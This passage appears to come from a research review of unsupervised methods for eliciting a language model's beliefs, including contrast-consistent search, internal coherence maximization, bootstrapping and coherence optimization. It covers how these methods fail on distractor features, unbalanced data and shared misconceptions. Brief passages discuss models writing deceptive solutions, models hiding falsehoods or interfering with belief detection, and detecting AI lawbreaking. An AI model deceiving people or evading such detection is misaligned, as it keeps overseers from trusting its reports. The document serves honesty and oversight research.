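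Swapping 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can divide answers into two groups but cannot identify which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both ways of labeling the groups on each test set and reported the more accurate one, so their reported accuracies use a little label information and cannot fall below 50%. They suggest that conjunctions could in principle identify the true group. "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the group that shrinks when the questions become conjunctions should be the true one.

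They tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. The averages below leave out T0, which had already been trained on nine of the ten datasets.

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Asking the model | 62.8% |
| Asking the model, then balancing its answers between the two options | 67.2% |
| Top principal component | 70.1% |
| CCS | 71.2% |
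| Probe trained on correct labels | 83.7% |

The principal-component variant takes the difference between the two activations in each pair, finds the direction along which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero along that direction, without using a consistency loss. It does almost as well as CCS, which suggests that on these datasets truth is often the most prominent difference between the two versions. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon product reviews averaged 71.8% on other datasets, so it had learned more than features specific to that task.

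In the test most relevant to honesty, Burns and colleagues tried to mislead the models by opening the prompt with questions that had wrong answers. Most of the models were robust to this, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the probe seems to have recovered correct answers that the model represented internally but did not output. However, openings with correct answers affected the models in much the same way, so the unfamiliar format may have reduced UnifiedQA's accuracy more than the wrong answers did. The result also depended on which activations the probe read. When it used those from the part of the network that produces the output, its accuracy fell from 81.0% to 73.5%, almost as much as the model's own. Burns and colleagues did not test CCS on models that lie.

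### Why the confidence term matters

Consistency contributes less to CCS than confidence does. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes on Llama-2-7B with one term removed at a time, using five datasets on which the full method worked well. Probes trained with only the confidence term scored 81% to 100%, while those trained with only the consistency term scored 60% to 70%. Using other ways to keep the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything did not make up for the missing confidence term, and those probes scored 58% to 77%.

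A probe that reads a direction along which the activations hardly vary might give the two versions of a question scores of 0.503 and 0.502. These add up to almost exactly one, but they carry no information about the answer. A direction along which the activations vary a lot might give 0.95 and 0.08, which add up to 1.03. These scores are slightly less consistent but far more useful, and the confidence term pushes the probe towards directions that produce them.

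This pull helps when truth is prominent in the activations, but it can lead the probe to an unrelated feature when something else is more prominent. Schouten and Bloem argue for selecting the probe's direction by relative consistency instead, which measures how well the two versions cancel out along a direction relative to how much the activations vary along it. Their method solves for that direction exactly and is about as accurate as CCS.

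An exact solution also avoids the random starting point that ordinary CCS needs. On some datasets, accuracy depended heavily on that starting point. On SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy averaged 71% over 30 starts, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem found that the contrast pairs in such datasets fail to isolate a single feature, so the probe can converge on several different directions.

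### Internal coherence maximization

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen and colleagues used a base model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), turns every question into a claim followed by the words "I think this Claim is", and labels each claim true or false. It then searches for the set of labels that lets the model best predict each label from the others.

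To score a set of labels, the model sees all the claims but one with their labels and predicts the label of the remaining claim. Adding up the log-probabilities over all N claims gives the mutual predictability of the labelled set D:

$$\mathcal{P}(D)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P\big(y_i\mid x_i,\;D\setminus(x_i,y_i)\big)$$

Here xᵢ is a claim and yᵢ its label. On its own, this score has an obvious loophole. If every label in the prompt is "True", the model will confidently predict "True" again. ICM therefore subtracts 𝓘(D), the number of contradictions in the set:

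$$U(D)=\alpha\,\mathcal{P}(D)-\mathcal{I}(D)$$

People supply the rules that define a contradiction. For example, two solutions to the same arithmetic problem cannot both be correct if their final answers differ. Similarly, the claims "reply A is better than reply B" and "reply B is better than reply A" cannot both be true.

Suppose the three claims are that the Nile is longer than the Thames, that the Thames is longer than the Nile, and that the Amazon is longer than the Seine. The first two contradict each other, so they need opposite labels. The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order. With invented probabilities and α equal to 1, four of the eight possible labellings might score as follows.

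| Nile, Thames, Amazon | Probability of each label, given the other two | 𝓟 | 𝓘 | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, false, true | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.32 |
| False, true, false | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | −1.53 | 0 | −1.53 |
| True, true, true | 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | −0.15 | 2 | −2.15 |
| True, false, false | 0.8, 0.8, 0.1 | −2.75 | 0 | −2.75 |

Labelling everything as true gives the most predictable labels, but the penalty lowers that labelling's score below that of the correct one. The second row reverses every correct label. CCS could not distinguish it from the first row, but ICM can, because ICM's labels are words whose meanings the model has already learned.

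The weight α matters. Wen and colleagues start with α at 50, which makes contradictions cheap. At that setting the all-true labelling would score −9.7 and the correct one −15.8. They found that maximising the score still left many contradictions, so their search also repairs them directly:

1. Give random labels to a few examples, typically eight, and repair any contradictions.
2. Choose another example, preferably one that a logical rule connects to examples already in the set. The search can also return to an example that already has a label, which lets it correct early mistakes.
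3. Give the example whichever label the model finds more likely, considering all the other labels.
4. If two labels now contradict each other, try the consistent combinations for that pair and choose the one with the highest score.
5. Keep the change if the total score has risen. If the score has fallen by an amount d, keep the change with probability exp(−d/T), and then return to step 2.

The temperature T starts at 10 and falls during the search. A change that lowers the score by one point has about a 90% chance of being accepted at the start and about a 43% chance after 2,000 steps. The search can therefore escape a poor set of labels early on and is less likely to undo improvements later. In a small test, the search needed two to four steps per example.

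Finally, the researchers fine-tune the base model on its own labels for three passes through the data. The fine-tuned model can judge a new claim without any examples in the prompt.

The search puts all the labelled examples in one prompt, so it cannot handle long documents. To avoid this limit, a larger-scale version of ICM divides the data into parts, fine-tunes a model on all but one, uses that model to relabel the part left out, and repeats.

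### How well ICM did

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three tasks with Llama 3.1 base models, using the 8-billion-parameter version for mathematics and the 70-billion-parameter version for the other two. On GSM8K, the model judges whether a solution to a school mathematics problem is correct. On TruthfulQA, it judges answers to questions that invite misconceptions. On Alpaca, it chooses the more helpful and harmless of two replies. The figures in all but the first and last columns are for models fine-tuned on about 2,000 to 2,600 examples.

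| Task | Base model, no examples | Correct labels | Human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM labels | CCS probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | about 48% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% | 53.0% |

On the first two tasks, ICM came within about one percentage point of training on the correct labels. On Alpaca, it beat training on human labels, but the task has no independent right answer. Each test answer is the majority vote of four people, while each training label came from one person. ICM therefore predicted majority preferences better than a model trained on individual opinions did, which is useful for a product but provides little evidence about honesty.

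ICM also beat Llama's official chat models by a wide margin. Wen and colleagues suggest that such models are already heavily optimised for popular benchmarks like these. But Wen, Ankner and colleagues note in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter summary of the work, that as far as they knew, the chat model had not been trained directly on the three tasks. The ICM model had been trained on thousands of claims in exactly the format of the test, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the quality of its labels.

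To test whether a pretrained model learns equally well from any labels that are mostly right, Wen and colleagues added random errors to the correct labels until they were exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did substantially worse with these labels than with ICM's. The researchers suspect that ICM's labels better fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes partly reflect what the model believes, as they should if the method is finding beliefs.

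ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. The researchers built a task in which the poem that mentioned the sun always counted as better, but they told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. A person still has to specify what to look for, by wording the task, and what counts as a contradiction.

### Simpler methods that come close

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, took ICM apart to see which pieces were responsible for its results. They tried four of them, alone or in combination:

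- Random examples: put a few claims in the prompt with random labels, half of them true and half false.
- Enforced consistency: when the model's judgements contradict one another, keep the one it is most confident about and change the rest to fit.
- Bootstrapping: let the model label some claims with no examples, use those labels as examples for a second round, and use the second round's labels as examples for a third.
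- Confident bootstrapping: do the same, but use only the labels the model is most confident about as examples. Over several rounds, this was not much better than ordinary bootstrapping.

They measured how far each method closed the gap between the untrained model and one given correct labels. If the untrained model scores 50% and correct labels raise it to 70%, a method that reaches 65% closes 75% of the gap. The ranges below cover GSM8K, TruthfulQA and Alpaca.

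| Method | Gap closed with examples in the prompt | Gap closed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with enforced consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

In the first row, the models were fine-tuned on the predictions the model made after seeing examples with random labels, not on the labels themselves.

Random labels carry no information about the answers, but the examples still show the model what kind of task it is and how to reply. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label worked almost as well as many with correct labels. On GSM8K, randomly labeled examples raised accuracy only to about 61%, compared with about 68% for correctly labeled ones.

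Enforcing consistency helps for a different reason. A model may lean towards answering "true" whatever the claim, and so accept both "reply A is better" and "reply B is better". Keeping only the more confident judgement cancels that bias. On Alpaca and GSM8K, models fine-tuned on their own first guesses, with only this correction, nearly matched models fine-tuned on correct labels.

Wen and colleagues regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success, whereas Shrivastava and colleagues found bootstrapping and consistency the most useful parts. In the comments on Wen and colleagues' forum post about ICM, a researcher mentoring follow-up experiments also became more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential, and another who was replicating the work found that consistency mattered much more. These views conflict less than they appear to, because bootstrapping chooses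 each new label based on earlier ones and so tends to produce labels that predict one another. The simpler methods call into question the need for ICM's computationally intensive search.

The compute ICM needs grows quickly with the number of examples, because it has to re-predict every label already in the set to decide whether to keep each new one. Labelling n examples therefore takes at least n²/2 predictions, or about 33,000 for 256 examples and 3.3 million for 2,560. On the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, Shrivastava and colleagues needed hours on four H200 chips to label 256 examples with ICM, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

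They also had trouble reproducing ICM. They used the published code with settings that the original team confirmed, but the accuracy of the Alpaca labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 examples. On the task of guessing which blog post a man wrote, accuracy peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Stopping at the peak would solve the problem, but a developer without correct labels can't tell when accuracy has peaked. Other researchers told them of similar difficulties.

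However, one member of the original team had replicated the results on another model with separate code, and *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei) has since applied ICM to three sets of moral questions. The problem may therefore be in the published code rather than the idea.

A separate weakness of the TruthfulQA result is that ICM's consistency rule there came from the answer key. The dataset gives several possible answers to each question. Two answers to the same question had to receive the same label if the key listed both as correct or both as wrong, and different labels otherwise. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that does not host its country's government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all wrong, so the model had to accept all four or reject all four. Anyone who knows that London is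 a capital can then reject Saint Petersburg without knowing anything about it.

Such pooling can raise accuracy a lot. If a model judges each of seven answers correctly 70% of the time, and its errors are independent, the majority judgement will be right 87% of the time. This may be why ICM beat GPT-4o's labels by nine points on TruthfulQA, which is unfortunately the benchmark closest to honesty, but by only two or three points on the other tasks.

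Accuracy improved more with extra training data when the labels were correct than when simple label-free methods were used. Shrivastava and colleagues increased the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 on the two tasks with enough data. Correct labels raised accuracy by about another ten points, while the simple label-free methods mostly did not improve at all. Some fell to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. The researchers did not test ICM at this size.

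They suggest that long training on correct labels teaches the model new things, whereas label-free methods can only draw out what it already knows. If so, the gap matters little for an honest reference model, because honesty requires a model to report its beliefs, not to acquire better ones. The collapses are more worrying, because a model that trains repeatedly on its own changing labels can end up with labels that reflect no belief at all.

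All of these tests were also easier than real use would be. The training sets contained roughly equal numbers of true and false claims, every claim had a definite answer, and no other feature stood out more than the truth.

### Why might coherent answers be true?

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers, χ, as the log-probability a model gives to the whole set when it predicts the answers one after another:

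$$\chi=\sum_{n}\log_2 P\big(a_n\mid a_1,\dots,a_{n-1}\big)$$

Each answer aₙ depends on the question and the earlier answers. ICM's mutual predictability is closely related, but it predicts each answer from all the others, including later ones. Bootstrapping approximates the search for coherent answers, and a debate between two copies of a model is a version of that search with two questions.

A model's answers to related questions can outweigh its first guess about one of them, so the most coherent set of answers need not contain the model's most likely answer to any single question. In the paper's example, a model predicts which sauces someone uses on burgers and fries. It gives a 30% chance to mayonnaise on both and splits the other 70% evenly among four combinations, which pair mustard or something else on the burger with ketchup or something else on the fries. For burgers alone, mustard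 has a 35% chance and mayonnaise 30%. But each combination containing mustard has only a 17.5% chance, so mayonnaise on both is the most coherent set.

Coherence also measures simplicity. A set of answers with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits to write down in a code based on the model's predictions, and in general a set takes −χ bits. A learner with few labels can find many sets of answers that fit them. Statisticians handle this with regularisation, which means subtracting a penalty for complicated solutions. Qiu and colleagues choose the set that maximises

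$$\text{accuracy on the labelled questions}-\sqrt{\frac{-2\chi+\log_2 e+\log_2(1/\delta)}{2N}}$$

where N is the number of labelled questions. The square root also limits how far accuracy on those questions can differ from accuracy on all of them, except with probability δ. With 10,000 labelled questions and δ at 1%, a set that takes 100 bits has a margin of about 10 percentage points, and one that takes 1,000 bits has a margin of about 32.

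The pretrained model acts here much like the reference model under a KL penalty. Answers with low probability under the pretrained model incur a penalty that only strong evidence can outweigh.

The main theorem concerns which model should define the penalty. According to Qiu and colleagues, the best choice is the one closest, in KL divergence, to the process that generates the correct answers, because that choice gives the highest guaranteed accuracy in the worst case. They argue that a pretrained model is the closest one available. Several assumptions stand behind this:

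- The order in which the model sees the answers must not affect their total probability. Real language models satisfy this only roughly.
- The guarantee covers extraordinarily unlucky cases. The theorem requires log₂(1/δ) to be much larger than the typical number of bits, so for a 100-bit set, δ must be far below one in 10³⁰.
- A better guarantee need not mean better results in ordinary cases. The researchers acknowledge this and have not compared coherence with other kinds of regularisation.
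- The theorem assumes some labelled questions, but ICM and bootstrapping have none. Qiu and colleagues reply that the pretrained model already contains the lessons of its training data, so maximising coherence alone should have the same effect. They present this as a conjecture with an informal argument.

For honesty, the weakest assumption is that a pretrained model is the best available guide to correct answers. Pretraining fits a model to what people write, so the penalty can favour a popular misconception over the truth. Qiu and colleagues accept that coherence can lead to a false set of answers. They say that for it to lead to the truth, the full set of true answers must at least be more probable under the model than a typical set the model would generate. A developer would need the correct answers to check whether this condition holds.

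Their experiments are small, but one directly concerns deception. They asked GPT-5 to write both honest solutions and incorrect but convincing ones for hard mathematics problems, then had a weak model with 0.6 billion parameters score them. The weak model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it scored each solution separately, but its scores also showed that honest solutions to related problems predicted one another better than deceptive ones did. The weak model could hardly have followed the mathematics, so coherence may reveal falsehoods that a judge cannot detect one at a time. However, GPT-5 wrote these falsehoods on request, and a model trained to deceive might keep its falsehoods consistent across problems.

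Pushing coherence too far also undid much of the gain in accuracy. A model with one billion parameters repeatedly revised each of its answers to 100 mathematics problems in light of the others. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to a peak that averaged 45.9% across runs, then fell to 35.6% by round 40. Identifying the peak round requires the correct answers.

In another experiment, which the researchers call lightly cherry-picked, Claude 3.5 Haiku revised its answers to 12 scientific and four emotional questions over 2,048 rounds. The scientific answers gradually took on the tone of the emotional ones, until the model described photosynthesis as "a sacred invitation". Answers that share a style are easier to predict from one another, whether or not they are true.

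## When does consistency find something other than truth?

Label-free methods tend to find whichever consistent feature stands out most to the model, which is often not truth. Methods meant to find a model's beliefs have instead picked up a random word at the end of the prompt, a professor's opinion, and the political leaning of a statement. Errors that most people share are the hardest case, because they are consistent with each other, stand out, and appear throughout the training text. Without correct labels, a developer may never notice that the method has found something other than truth.

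### Why every yes-or-no feature satisfies CCS

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe to give the two versions of a question opposite, confident scores. Burns and colleagues hoped that few features besides truth would meet this condition. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can meet it perfectly.

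Suppose the questions ask whether film reviews are positive, and each prompt mentions the opinion of a character called Alice. One version of each question ends by calling the review positive, the other by calling it negative. Let h be 1 if Alice thinks the review is positive and 0 if she thinks it is negative. The proof then runs as follows:

1. Give the "positive" version a score of h and the "negative" version a score of 1 − h.
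2. The consistency term is [h − (1 − (1 − h))]², which equals (h − h)², or 0.
3. One of the two scores is always 0, so the confidence term, the square of the smaller score, is also 0.
4. The total loss is therefore 0 for every review, and no probe can do better.

This probe ignores the review and gives a high score whenever the ending agrees with Alice. The steps would work equally well if h recorded whether the review mentions a dog. With 20 questions, each of the roughly one million possible sets of answers has a probe with zero loss, so the loss alone rules out none of them. Schouten and Bloem also point out that any yes-or-no variable should have this kind of consistency.

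Normalisation does not solve the problem, because it removes only what all the "positive" versions share and what all the "negative" versions share. If Alice likes half of the reviews, half of the endings in each group agree with her, so normalisation keeps the difference between agreeing and disagreeing with her, just as it keeps the difference between true and false.

Real probes seldom reach a loss of exactly zero, so Farquhar and colleagues also proved a more general result. For any probe and any set of answers, there is another probe that gives those answers and has the same loss. The new probe subtracts both scores from 1 on each question where the original gives an unwanted answer. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. Their sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, and the most confident score is still 0.1 away from 0 or 1, so neither term of the loss changes. The proof uses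 a corrected confidence term that treats scores near 0 and near 1 alike, because the original term slightly favours low scores.

These theorems show that the unwanted probes exist, but not that training will find them. A standard CCS probe is linear, so it can detect agreement with Alice only if the model represents that agreement along some direction in its activations. Which feature the probe learns depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure.

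### What the probes found in practice

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and on two versions of the 11-billion-parameter T5, one fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared CCS with the top principal component and k-means, which sorts activations into two clusters. All three models are now several generations old.

In one experiment, the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film-review prompts. Chinchilla's probes had classified the original reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. The principal component and k-means separated the prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed", and so did many of the CCS probes, depending on their random starting point. On a topic-classification task, the correct answer remained more prominent than the added word, and the principal component and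 k-means stayed accurate.

Nobody would leave such words in a real dataset, so the researchers tried an opinion instead. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everybody copies and attributed a randomly chosen opinion of each review to her. On Chinchilla and the ordinary T5, mentioning her opinion once made the methods predict it instead of the review's sentiment. On the instruction-following T5, the researchers had to repeat it several times. The probes may have detected only whether the final word matched the word in her opinion, rather than a representation of what she believed.

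Another experiment removed that simple clue by leaving Alice's answer to the final question out of the prompt. The prompt described her as an anti-capitalist who deliberately gives the wrong topic for any text about a company. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers about companies while remaining accurate on other topics. The other label-free methods mostly gave the correct topic, and the effect did not appear on the instruction-following T5.

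The methods were also sensitive to ordinary changes in wording. On TruthfulQA, probes on Chinchilla were more accurate when the prompt included instructions to take each question literally and avoid common myths than when it was plain. The differences were less systematic for the other two models. A method that reads settled beliefs should not need such instructions, and a developer without labels could not know which prompt worked better.

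Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still contained the correct answers. The label-free methods often found something else.

### Could truth still be the easiest feature to find?

Farquhar and colleagues accept that truth could be the most prominent feature in a given model. With ordinary prompts it often seemed to be, and instruction training made one model less affected by distractors. But a label-free method's success depends on how the particular model represents the particular dataset, which the developer has to establish by experiment.

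A probe that is accurate in one setting may not be accurate in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that 70 of 100 CCS runs produced probes that were at least 90% accurate on general factual questions asked on their own. When the same questions came after a longer conversation, those probes often did worse than guessing. A probe that scores below 50% mostly labels true answers as false, which would be worse for training a reference model than random labels.

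A developer might try to exclude other features by demanding more kinds of consistency, such as the rule about conjunctions that Burns and colleagues suggested. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people, and these can satisfy the same rules of logic as the model's own beliefs. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few such features, so researchers could list them all and identify its own beliefs, but Farquhar and colleagues expect there to be many.

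*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) provides some evidence that models represent truth separately from popular belief. The direction found by a probe for what people in a particular era believed was almost at right angles to that of a truth probe. This is encouraging, but the researchers needed labelled statements to train the truth probe, and they warn that it might track coherence or likelihood instead of belief.

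The proofs cover only CCS, but internal coherence maximization (ICM), which selects labels that predict one another, could have a similar problem. Suppose every prompt in a set of hard mathematics problems includes a professor's answer. After seeing several labels that match the professor's answers, a model might predict the next such label with 99% confidence, compared with 70% for a correct label. Over 100 problems, the log-probabilities would total about −1 for the professor's labels and −36 for the correct ones. ICM would choose the professor's answers, which need not contradict one another.

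### Testing more realistic data

Canavan and colleagues (February 2026) tested a wider range of methods on data with three difficulties that the usual benchmarks lack. In their datasets, another feature stands out more than truth, one kind of answer is much more common than the other, or some questions have no definite answer. They assumed a developer has a pretrained model, easy questions with labels, and hard questions without them. All the methods have the model judge a claim without written reasoning.

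| Method | How it judges a claim | Correct labels used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | Compares the model's probabilities for "true" and "false" | None |
| Random examples | Does the same after examples with random labels | None |
| Bootstrapping | Does the same after examples the model labelled in earlier rounds | None |
| CCS or top principal component | Reads a direction in the activations | None |
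| Easy-to-hard probe | Reads a direction in the activations | Easy questions only |
| CCS plus easy labels | Trains one probe on both objectives | Easy questions only |
| Ensemble | Combines 128 or 256 probes | None, or easy questions only |

The easy questions asked which of two numbers is larger. For comparison, the researchers tested random probes and methods that used correct labels for the hard questions. They used Llama 3.1 8B for the tests of prominent features and unbalanced mathematics data, Llama 3.1 70B for unanswerable questions, and both models for computer commands. They did not test fine-tuning, and they replaced ICM with bootstrapping, which takes less compute.

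Some results may be better than a developer could achieve without labels. For the unsupervised probes, the team used correct answers to decide which end of the direction meant "true". They also read the activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on ordinary mathematics questions.

### When something else stands out more

The researchers gave the model a correct and an incorrect solution to each GSM8K mathematics problem and asked which was better. They added one feature to a randomly chosen solution in each pair, so the feature carried no information about which solution was correct. In some versions, the feature was a statement that a professor had reached the same answer. In others, it was extra exclamation marks and other punctuation, or a different tense.

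| Added feature | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Changed by less than 5 points |
| Different tense | Changed by less than 2 points |

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's agreement matters more because it stands out more to the model. Another explanation is that the model reasonably treated the professor's opinion as evidence, since nothing available to it indicated that the opinion was random. A method that followed the professor would then report the model's real, though mistaken, judgement. Either way, training a reference model on those labels could teach it to agree with authority.

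The researchers also used LIAR, a collection of political statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The statements' accuracy was uncorrelated with their political leaning, left-wing or right-wing. Every method tracked political leaning when the prompt asked about it. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, every method except the ensembles of principal components still tracked political leaning more closely than accuracy. This may be partly because an 8-billion-parameter model does not know whether many of these statements are accurate. But an honest answer would then be a probability close to 50%, so sorting statements by political leaning is still a serious failure.

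The third dataset contained comments from news sites. When the task in the prompt was to judge whether a comment was sexually explicit, predictions from every method except bootstrapping matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better. A clear prompt therefore does not guarantee that a label-free method will predict the intended property.

### When most answers are the same

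A developer searching for rare AI misconduct may have thousands of harmless examples and almost no harmful ones. In a forum post about the experiments, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues explain why CCS should perform poorly on such data. If every claim in the training data is false, every "yes" version is false and every "no" version is true. When CCS subtracts each group's average to remove the difference between "yes" and "no", it also removes the difference between true and false.

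A simple model shows how quickly the signal shrinks. Let a version's activation be +1 if it is true and −1 if it is false, and let p be the share of claims that are true. After normalisation, the variance of the "yes" activations is

$$p\,[2(1-p)]^2+(1-p)\,(2p)^2=4p(1-p)$$

The variance in truth across the claims, as a fraction of its maximum, is 1 when half of the claims are true, 0.04 when 99% are, and 0 when all are. As truth accounts for less of the variation, the probe becomes more likely to track another feature.

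The results on GSM8K only partly matched this prediction. When every solution in the training data was correct, CCS and the principal component did much worse than on balanced data, as expected. When every solution was wrong, they did about as well as on balanced data or better, which surprised the researchers. This may be because wrong solutions vary in how obviously wrong they are, so some useful variation remains after normalisation.

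Detecting malicious computer commands was harder. Canavan and colleagues used sequences of ten steps in which GPT-4o mini either carried out a task honestly or tried to download and run a dummy malware file. They measured AUROC, here the chance that a method rates a safe sequence as safer than a malicious one. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe scored above 0.75. It scored 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter model but 0.67 on the smaller one. The imbalance did not affect this probe because it had learned only from number comparisons.

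Performance was already poor on balanced commands. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (March 2026), a shorter account of the work, attributes this partly to features such as answer length. Another unintended clue in the dataset was that 58% of the safe sequences, but none of the malicious ones, included at least one command from a weaker model. A method could therefore get some answers right by recognising which model wrote a command instead of judging whether the command was dangerous.

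### When a question has no definite answer

An honest model should be less confident about a contested political opinion than about simple arithmetic. To test this, the researchers mixed GSM8K solutions with liberal and conservative claims about what governments should do. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong solutions low scores, and political claims scores in between.

They measured how much of the variation in all the scores came from differences among the mathematics scores. If G is the set of mathematics scores, P the set of political scores and X an equal mixture of the two, then

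$$\text{relative confidence}=\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)},\qquad \mathrm{Var}(X)=\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)+\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P)+\tfrac14(\mu_G-\mu_P)^2$$

where μ is the average score in each set. Invented scores show how the measure responds to different kinds of behaviour:

| Behaviour | Mathematics scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suitably unsure about politics | Half +2, half −2 | Half +0.5, half −0.5 | 94% |
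| Equally confident about both | Half +2, half −2 | Half +2, half −2 | 50% |
| Separates the two subjects | Half +2.5, half +1.5 | Half −1.5, half −2.5 | 3% |

Every method that lacked correct labels for the hard questions scored below 60%, although some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics problems. Several purely unsupervised methods did very badly because they had learned to separate mathematics from politics. Bootstrapping failed in a different way, by marking every liberal answer as correct. A reference model trained on such labels could learn to present one side's opinions as fact.

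Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that this mixture is unrealistic because the two kinds of question look so different. A real dataset might contain hard and easy questions on the same subject, so a method would have less opportunity to sort by subject. The overconfidence seen with bootstrapping could still occur.

### Ensembles and easy questions

The team tried two remedies. The first is an ensemble, which combines many probes in the hope that at least some track the truth. The second adds labelled easy questions, which might steer a method away from irrelevant features in the hard ones. For example, a probe that detects political leaning should not help decide which of two numbers is larger.

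One way to build an ensemble without labels is by consensus. The method adds probes one at a time and reverses any probe that disagrees with the current ensemble on more than half of the examples. The result depends on what most of the probes detect, so if most of them track political leaning, the ensemble will too.

The other way is to weight each probe by its performance on the easy questions. The weights grow exponentially with AUROC, so a probe that scores 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one that scores 0.5. Canavan and colleagues also trained individual probes on the CCS loss for hard questions and the correct labels for easy ones at the same time.

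These methods helped in some tests but were not reliable. Ensembles of principal components avoided the influence of political leaning on LIAR but not that of toxicity on the news comments. When the prompt mentioned a professor's opinion, giving every probe's scores the same variance made the ensembles worse. A separate attempt to normalise clusters of similar activations hardly helped CCS or the principal component. No method, with or without these remedies, did well on all three challenges.

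An ensemble of different language models has a similar weakness if the models make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten AI judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The usual formula for n correlated judges with an average correlation ρ gives the equivalent number of independent ones:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}=\frac{10}{1+9\times0.21}\approx3.5$$

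Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/ρ, or about 4.8. Better models may not help either, since Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more dependent among highly accurate frontier judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly found more correlation among accurate models and among those from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using trusted examples to choose a voting method, which still requires some correct labels.

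### Errors that most people share

Developers can delete a professor's opinion from a prompt once they recognise the problem. A widespread misconception is harder to remove because it is part of what the model has learned. For example, the myth that people use only 10% of their brains fits well with other false claims, such as that most of the brain lies idle and that training could unlock it. A model also needs to represent the myth to predict the many texts that repeat it, so the myth may stand out more than the correction.

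Easy questions do little to distinguish a probe that tracks truth from one that tracks what people think is true. People know which of two numbers is larger, for example, so both probes would do equally well on that question. Friedl and colleagues identify the same problem in training a model with rewards.

Checking a method against human labels could favour the wrong feature. Suppose a developer has 100 labelled questions, and ten of the labels repeat common misconceptions. A probe for popular opinion would match all 100 labels, while a perfect truth probe would match only 90, so the developer would choose the probe for popular opinion.

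Studies differ on how many of these errors models repeat. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) compared people and language models on 28 statements about autism. On average, the models got 44.8% wrong and the people got 36.2% wrong. GPT-4, the best model, got 41.6% wrong. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) reports the opposite for myths about psychology. GPT-4 is an old model, and newer ones may repeat fewer myths. Both studies also measured the models' answers, which may differ from what the models believe.

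A method can label a myth as true because the model believes it, or because the method has picked out popular opinion even though the model knows better. The labels look identical in both cases, but in the first, a reference model trained on them would be honest but wrong. In the second, training on them would teach the model to say things it does not believe.

### Why failures can go unnoticed

A developer with no correct answers to check against has to judge a method by other signs, and most of them are unreliable. A low CCS loss is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, because a probe for any other yes-or-no feature can have the same loss. Agreement between methods is not much stronger evidence. Farquhar and colleagues found that CCS and the principal component agreed with each other more often than their separate accuracies would predict, even though only CCS uses consistency. Both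 could have found the same wrong feature.

Good results on a standard benchmark can also mislead, because the benchmark may lack the feature that causes trouble in real use. Canavan and colleagues describe a developer who wants to detect AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice. The developer has no confirmed cases to test the method on, so the method could fail unnoticed until it caused serious harm. Their experiments did not cover models that deliberately interfere with attempts to detect their beliefs.

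A developer can run some checks without knowing the correct answers, such as reversing the professor's opinion, rewording the question or adding an irrelevant sentence to see whether the method's answer changes. If it does, the method is relying on something it should ignore. Farquhar and colleagues propose tests of this kind, and Canavan and colleagues recommend trying methods on datasets that contain known traps. But a developer can test only for features that someone has thought of. Popular misconceptions are especially hard to test for this way because the prompt contains no opinion to reverse.

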